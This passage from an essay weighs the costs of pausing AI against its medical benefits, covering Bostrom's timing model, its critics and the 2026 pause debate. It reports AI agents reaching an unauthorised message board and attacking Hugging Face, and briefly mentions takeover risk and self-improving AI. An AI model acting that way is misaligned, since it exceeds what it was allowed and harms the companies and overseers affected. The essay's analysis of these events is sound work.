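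Tom Houlden extended Jones's model to include growth without AI and the possibility of making AI safer during a pause. His post, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), was later corrected because the code behind its table of best pauses had found local optima rather than the best overall answers. The corrected code recommends a pause in some of the cases. Binder's earlier paper, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), found that catastrophe risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. It also found that people who care only about their own survival should accept more risk, so giving them safer AI might lead them to launch sooner.

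### Objections about future people and consent

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, says Bostrom has influenced him more than almost anyone else on the subject. But in *Full speed ahead!* he calls the paper's support for hurrying "abhorrent" in present circumstances. His first objection is that it leaves out everyone not yet born. Bostrom limits himself to living people in one sentence, which Häggström argues is a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the conclusion while others use it in the debate over a pause.

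Commenters on the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, made the same objection. One reran the timing model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting catastrophe probability of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the delay grew from eight months to 11 years. Expected remaining life fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and by Bostrom's formula the catastrophe probability at launch fell from about 19% to 6%.

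Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but sees it as one voice in a "moral parliament", in which several moral theories each have some say. He thinks it useful to work out what each theory implies. He also argued that governments behave much more as if they served their current citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. Another commenter supported him by citing a survey in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked straightforwardly.

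The critics' argument is stronger on policy. Giving future people less weight is very different from giving them none, and in the rerun a modest amount of concern for them lengthens the delay from months to a decade. Bostrom is right that governments often neglect the distant future, but even a politician who spends little on nuclear waste would be horrified to learn that no more children would ever be born.

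Häggström's second objection is that nobody has asked the people whose lives are at stake. He would want the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched superintelligence, and he points out that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent. He expects that ordinary people would reject even a 1% risk of dying in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. The surgery analogy is weak here as well, because a patient chooses the operation and risks only their own life.

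Jan Kulveit, who works on AI safety, similarly argued on LessWrong that existing people want things the model omits, such as happy children and a world that continues. Bostrom answered that analysing the trade-offs can inform a patient's choice without taking it away. He noted that some people would want a slower launch for their grandchildren's sake, and others a faster one for their parents'. He also expects the real decision to come from processes that are far from ideal, so he thinks it is worth asking which way people should push. These are good reasons to do the calculation, but they do not establish that anyone may act on the result without consent.

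Consent would be hard to get partly because the same benefit justifies different risks for different people. Suppose AI medicine adds 20 years to everyone's life. The break-even probability of death is 71% for someone with eight years left and 25% for someone with 60 years left. Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch than the young and the healthy. He argues that if policy gives priority to the worse off, the best launch date moves earlier.

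Bostrom writes in a footnote that the catastrophe probability can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A commenter sharpened the complaint by pointing out that the launch-or-never model then rates a 97% chance of killing everyone the same as certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing a random group may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Both replies rely on values the model leaves out, so they also count against using its break-even probability as a guide to action.

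### Objections to the assumed benefit

One commenter on LessWrong called the 1,400-year figure arbitrary. Bostrom agreed that it was "picked somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even when risk is high, and advised readers not to focus on exact figures. He added that once the model includes discounting and the diminishing value of extra years, even lifespans of a billion years would not make an immediate launch the best choice, except in extreme cases. That is true, but the number still matters a great deal in the undiscounted versions of the model.

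Another commenter asked who would receive the extra years. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got 1,400 years and everyone else got 40, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours, and the break-even catastrophe probability would fall to about one in 80,000. Bostrom's paper discusses how the best launch date differs between groups, but not how the benefits would be shared, and its models give the longer life to everyone who survives. The example is extreme, because medicines usually spread beyond the rich as they get cheaper. But a treatment that reached a tenth of the world's people would have to count for a tenth as much as one that reached everyone.

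The model also assumes that death rates drop as soon as the launch succeeds. Bostrom himself writes that AI systems just short of superintelligence are unlikely to reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then time to reach enough people. If new medicine also took ten years to arrive after the launch, the break-even probability for a guaranteed 1,400 years of life would fall from 97% to 96% without discounting, and from 44% to 31% at a 3% discount rate.

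Several commenters asked why superintelligence should be the only route to much longer lives. One noted that Bostrom models ordinary medicine slowing ageing but never estimates how likely that is. In that scenario, death rates fall before superintelligence is launched to a level that implies a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence were already available and had a 50% chance of causing catastrophe, the best pause would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3. Bostrom replied that progress on longevity has been slow but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he counted as a reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

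Some benefit claims can support both faster and slower AI development. If Insilico or another company using specialised scientific models found a drug that slowed ageing, supporters of rapid development would probably cite it as proof of what AI can do. In Bostrom's model, the same drug would be a reason to wait longer before launching a more dangerous AI system, because fewer people would die in the meantime.

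## What a pause would delay

In 2026, people who argued about slowing AI rarely used calculations like Bostrom's. Company leaders, politicians and bloggers disagreed about whether a slowdown would keep cures from patients, and few said which AI systems used in science it would stop.

### What each side asked for

In July about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents got onto an unauthorised message board and exchanged about 70,000 messages in a week. Around 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, an AI software company, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). On 28 July Amodei and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies petitioned the US government to help slow AI development, according to ARY News' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026).

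US Senator Bernie Sanders went further on 3 September, calling for an immediate pause on advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for violations. His post cited a description of the agents by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who replied that pausing now would make an AI takeover more likely. Patel asked what the pause would be for, and said he would support one to make sure that AI systems are well monitored and share human aims before they start to improve themselves rapidly.

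Days later Jacob Coxon, a leading researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that without a slowdown there was "a strong chance that we could all die". On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments try to coordinate worldwide. He wanted an extra year or two for safety work before AI reaches critical levels of ability, and wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, reported that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk quickly agreed that a slower pace was needed.

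President Trump rejected the appeals because he wanted to keep the US lead over China, and Beijing called them "fearmongering", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. In November, Amodei (2026) asked in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for laws that would include speed limits on self-improving AI, but he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's benefits.

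Other supporters of AI argued that any slowdown would delay life-saving medicines. The Center for Humane Technology's *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer* describes the argument that if superintelligence can cure cancer, anyone who slows it down is "essentially letting people die". Primack and Rychlewski answered in Axios that rhetoric is "no substitute for results". They noted that venture capitalists had put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade and that very few of the resulting medicines had got past Phase II trials.

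That answer works against the claim that AI is already producing cures, but it is weaker against the prediction that future models will produce them, since those models can't have results yet.

Amodei has also made his forecast harder to defend. In 2024 he counted 5 to 10 years from the arrival of powerful AI. In September 2026 he wrote that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years", which means between 2031 and 2036. Human trials take so long that most of the drugs needed to meet even the 2036 date would have to be in trials already.

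### Which kind of AI produced which results

The table sorts the main results by the kind of AI behind them.

| Result | Kind of AI | When AI did its part | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (psoriasis) | Physics-based simulation and machine learning | By 2020 | Under FDA review |
| Rentosertib (lung fibrosis) | Specialised | 2019–2021 | In Phase III |
| Intismeran (melanoma) | Specialised | Since 2019, for each patient | Phase III goals met, according to its makers |
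| AlphaFold's protein structures | Specialised | 2021 | In wide use, no clear effect on drugs yet |
| GNoME's and MatterGen's crystals | Specialised | 2023–2025 | No known product |
| Hurricane forecasts | Specialised | Since 2025 | In use |
| New theorems | Frontier | 2026 | Proved, little practical use yet |
| Enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats | Frontier | 2026 | Function unknown |

Intismeran has the strongest new result. Merck and Moderna have announced that the vaccine met its Phase III goals of delaying the cancer's return and its spread to distant parts of the body. Primack and Rychlewski call this the most notable late-stage use of AI, but add that the AI helps doctors make decisions about individual patients and is not wholesale drug development.

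If companies had stopped building larger general models at the start of 2022, before ChatGPT, all three drugs would probably be as far along as they are today. The drugs now in late trials don't support the claim that slowing frontier models delays medicines. With the same pause, most of the theorems would still be unproved, and Anthropic would not have found the enzyme system.

But this sorting is biased against frontier models. Any drug that reached Phase III by 2026 had to start years earlier, when general models were too weak to help. If a frontier model suggested a new drug target today, and the work before human trials took 18 months and the trials ten years, patients would get the drug in 2038. So although the table is a fair guide to what a past pause would have delayed, it is a poor guide to the effects of a future one.

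### Three versions of a pause

Early pause proposals typically would have banned only models trained with more than a set amount of computing, such as the amount used for GPT-4. Sanders's phrase "advanced AI development" could cover much more. The next table compares a ban on larger general models, a ban on all new models, and limits on who may use AI and for what.

| Activity | No larger general models | No new models of any kind | Limits on deployment |
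|---|---|---|---|
| Trials already under way | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| Drug design with specialised models | Continues | Continues with existing models | Continues, unless the limits cover biology tools |
| Research with frontier models | Continues with existing models | Continues with existing models | Continues inside AI companies, restricted elsewhere |
| Retraining specialised models on new data | Continues | Stops | Continues |
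| Gains that need stronger general models | Delayed | Delayed | Delayed for outsiders |

Trials would continue in every case because they test molecules that already exist. Takeda would still get its FDA decision in March 2027, and Insilico would still be enrolling patients.

#### No larger general models

The first version would slow science the least in the short run. A limit set at GPT-4's level would now ban models that people use every day, so a realistic version would freeze general models at their present size. Mathematicians could keep using the models that produced the results of 2026. OpenAI tried most of its 4,000 problems with a single prompt, so more attempts with the same model would probably solve more of them.

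Biologists could also still do a lot more with the AI they already have. Pierson, the Berkeley professor who argued that AI lacks the data to cure cancer quickly, describes existing systems as "formidable and underused" in *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*. Her PhD students, who used to write code to analyse medical data, now describe the analysis in plain English and AI does it.

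A commenter on the forum post *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* claims that if AI stopped getting smarter in 2027, economic growth would still rise comfortably above 5% a year as people adapted it to uses such as robotics. That figure for the whole economy is a guess, since no one has yet measured a rise in the output of science as a whole from existing models. People who favour a pause can't count on such growth to make it painless.

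Amodei's pacing is milder than this version. Companies would keep training larger models but take longer to test them, so scientists would get each model some months later.

#### No new models of any kind

A ban on all new models would do the most damage to medicine and weather forecasting. Moderna could keep choosing vaccine fragments with its existing algorithm, but it could not retrain it on trial results showing which fragments work. Hurricane forecasters could not update their models with data from new storms. GNoME improved because its developers retrained the network after every round of calculations, and a ban would stop that process after one round.

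It would also be hard to decide what a pause should cover. A pause would probably allow physics-based simulation of the kind Nimbus used, because it applies known equations, but not the machine learning that Nimbus used alongside it. Ageing clocks are also models trained on data, as are many routine tools of medical statistics.

This version would give little extra protection against the danger that started the dispute, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were general-purpose. It could add some protection against misuse, because a specialised biology model might help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

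#### Limits on deployment

Researchers briefly experienced the third version in June 2026. Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 and, fearing people might use it to develop bioweapons, stopped it from answering most basic biology questions. Anthropic called the block temporary, but Pierson points out that it made the model far less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors. A couple of days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic shut it down entirely.

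Limits of this kind immediately take a tool away from scientists but do little about AI that companies use internally. OpenAI's October manuscripts came from an unreleased model, and an internal Anthropic model found the solution to the invariant subspace problem. Both companies could continue such work while outside mathematicians lost access. They could also keep using AI to help build its successors, which is the first reason Amodei gives for slowing down. Governments could reduce the harm to science by exempting laboratories they have vetted.

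### The cost to patients

The case against a pause depends on future cures that need stronger general models. Mathematics provides the best precedent. In 2022 few people expected general-purpose models to prove famous conjectures within five years, and a freeze that year would have prevented those proofs without anyone knowing what they had missed. Stronger models could bring similarly unexpected advances in medicine, although testing them would take far longer.

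*The costs of caution*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, argues more generally that anyone who thinks people might cure cancer by 2200 should expect advanced AI to bring the date much closer. A commenter objected that curing cancer doesn't require AI as capable as people at everything, and that there is a middle ground between racing to build such AI and stopping. The objection is plausible for the drugs in trials today. For diseases whose causes nobody understands, neither side has evidence about what kind of AI would be enough.

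Transformer puts cancer deaths at more than 188,000 a week, or about 9.8 million a year. If stronger AI would cut them by 95%, as Amodei suggested in 2024, and a one-year pause delayed that reduction by a full year, about 9.3 million people would die who could have lived longer. If stronger AI had a 10% chance of bringing that reduction, the expected number of such deaths would be about 930,000.

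By the same arithmetic, a pause that led to 9.3 million deaths would break even in expected lives if it cut the chance that everyone dies by 0.12 percentage points, since about eight billion people are alive. The threshold is higher if all diseases are counted. For cancer, it is lower if years of life are counted instead of deaths, because many patients are old.

Stronger AI may also not be enough to get new treatments to patients sooner. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor at NaviMed Capital, told Primack and Rychlewski that the biggest costs are in Phase II and III trials. He fears that AI will help there mainly with statistics and regulatory documents, and not with recruiting patients at hundreds of hospitals. Robert Nelsen of Arch Venture Partners, who is more optimistic, expects AI to transform the industry, but only after AI has more biological data and regulators move faster.

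During a pause on larger models, researchers could collect that data and regulators could reform trials. Later models would then have more data to learn from, and cures would be delayed by less than the length of the pause. This work would also partly answer Patel's question about what a pause is for.

### Whether a stop would last

A pause would do far more harm if AI development never resumed. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), the pseudonymous writer wolajacy argues that AI progress depends only on steady improvement in computer chips and a rapid rise in investment. Investors act on momentum, so a pause would probably frighten them off and cause an "AI winter", leaving only the slow improvement in chips. On this view, never building superintelligence is worse than a moderate risk of extinction, because without it everyone alive would die anyway.

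Suppose a one-year pause has an 80% chance of ending on time and a 20% chance of turning into a 20-year winter. The expected delay is then 4.8 years, most of it from the small chance of a winter. In the cancer example, a pause would have to cut the chance of everyone dying by about 0.56 percentage points, instead of 0.12, to be worthwhile.

Twenty days before wolajacy's post, Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, called the fear of a permanent stop "kind of crazy", though she allowed that she might be missing something. She compared it to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again. She argued that people won't forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe.

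Grace argues persuasively against the idea that a pause would last forever, but wolajacy's argument applies even to a pause of a few decades. Most people now over 60 would not live to see the end of a 30-year pause, so for them it would differ little from a permanent one.

Patel's warning about a pause conflicts with wolajacy's. Patel expects companies to keep adding computing capacity during a pause, which would let them train much larger models as soon as it ended and make up some of the lost time. Cures would then be delayed by less than the length of the pause, but the sudden jump in the models' abilities would be more dangerous. If investors withdrew instead, companies would have no stock of new computers, so there would be no jump and patients would wait much longer for cures. A limit on larger models that let companies keep selling existing ones would make a collapse in investment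 less likely.

Both writers are too sure of themselves. Wolajacy describes a lost future as "exactly what will happen" if people try to pause AI, though there has been no earlier pause on this scale to judge by. Grace calls it an "obvious pragmatic fact" that the stakes of too much regulation are "minuscule" beside those of too little. She is right if a pause would remove a sizeable risk of extinction. But if a one-year pause cut that risk by only 0.01 percentage points and AI were about to cure cancer, the pause would cause more deaths than it prevented.

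### Who does the waiting

The main argument for a pause is that a delayed cure can still arrive later, whereas extinction is permanent and would prevent every future cure. A year's delay to a drug is a small loss for humanity as a whole, but it is permanent for the people who die that year without the drug. The argument depends on there being far fewer of them than a catastrophe would kill.

The forum post *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* challenges a stronger argument for delay, that extinction would be astronomically bad because it would end the spread of intelligence through the universe. The post argues that AI systems could still spread if they replaced humanity, so the loss would be confined to the eight billion people now alive. Those people would also benefit from faster cures, so the harm from delay looks larger by comparison. This reply works only for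 people who would value a universe of AI systems about as much as one with human descendants. Even then, eight billion deaths are more than 800 times as many as a one-year delay to a cancer cure would cause.

The essay by Pierson, whom Amodei once mentored, is unusual because she is among the people a delay would harm. She is 35, and her mutation gives carriers a one in four risk of breast cancer by 40. Her mother, who has the same mutation, was diagnosed at 45. Shortly before the essay appeared, surgeons removed Pierson's ovaries, which caused immediate menopause and ended her chance of conceiving naturally.

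She writes that she would cheer for more powerful AI if curing cancer were its only result. She wants it to come more slowly, and will wait "a little longer for a cure," because its effects are much broader and institutions are not ready for them. She gives the confused release of Fable 5 as an example.

Her choice counts against the claim that slowing AI means abandoning patients, since at least one person at high risk prefers a slowdown. But she doesn't expect AI to cure cancer soon, so she expects to lose little by waiting. Someone with cancer who had about six years to live and believed Amodei's dates could share all her worries about AI and still want it to go faster.
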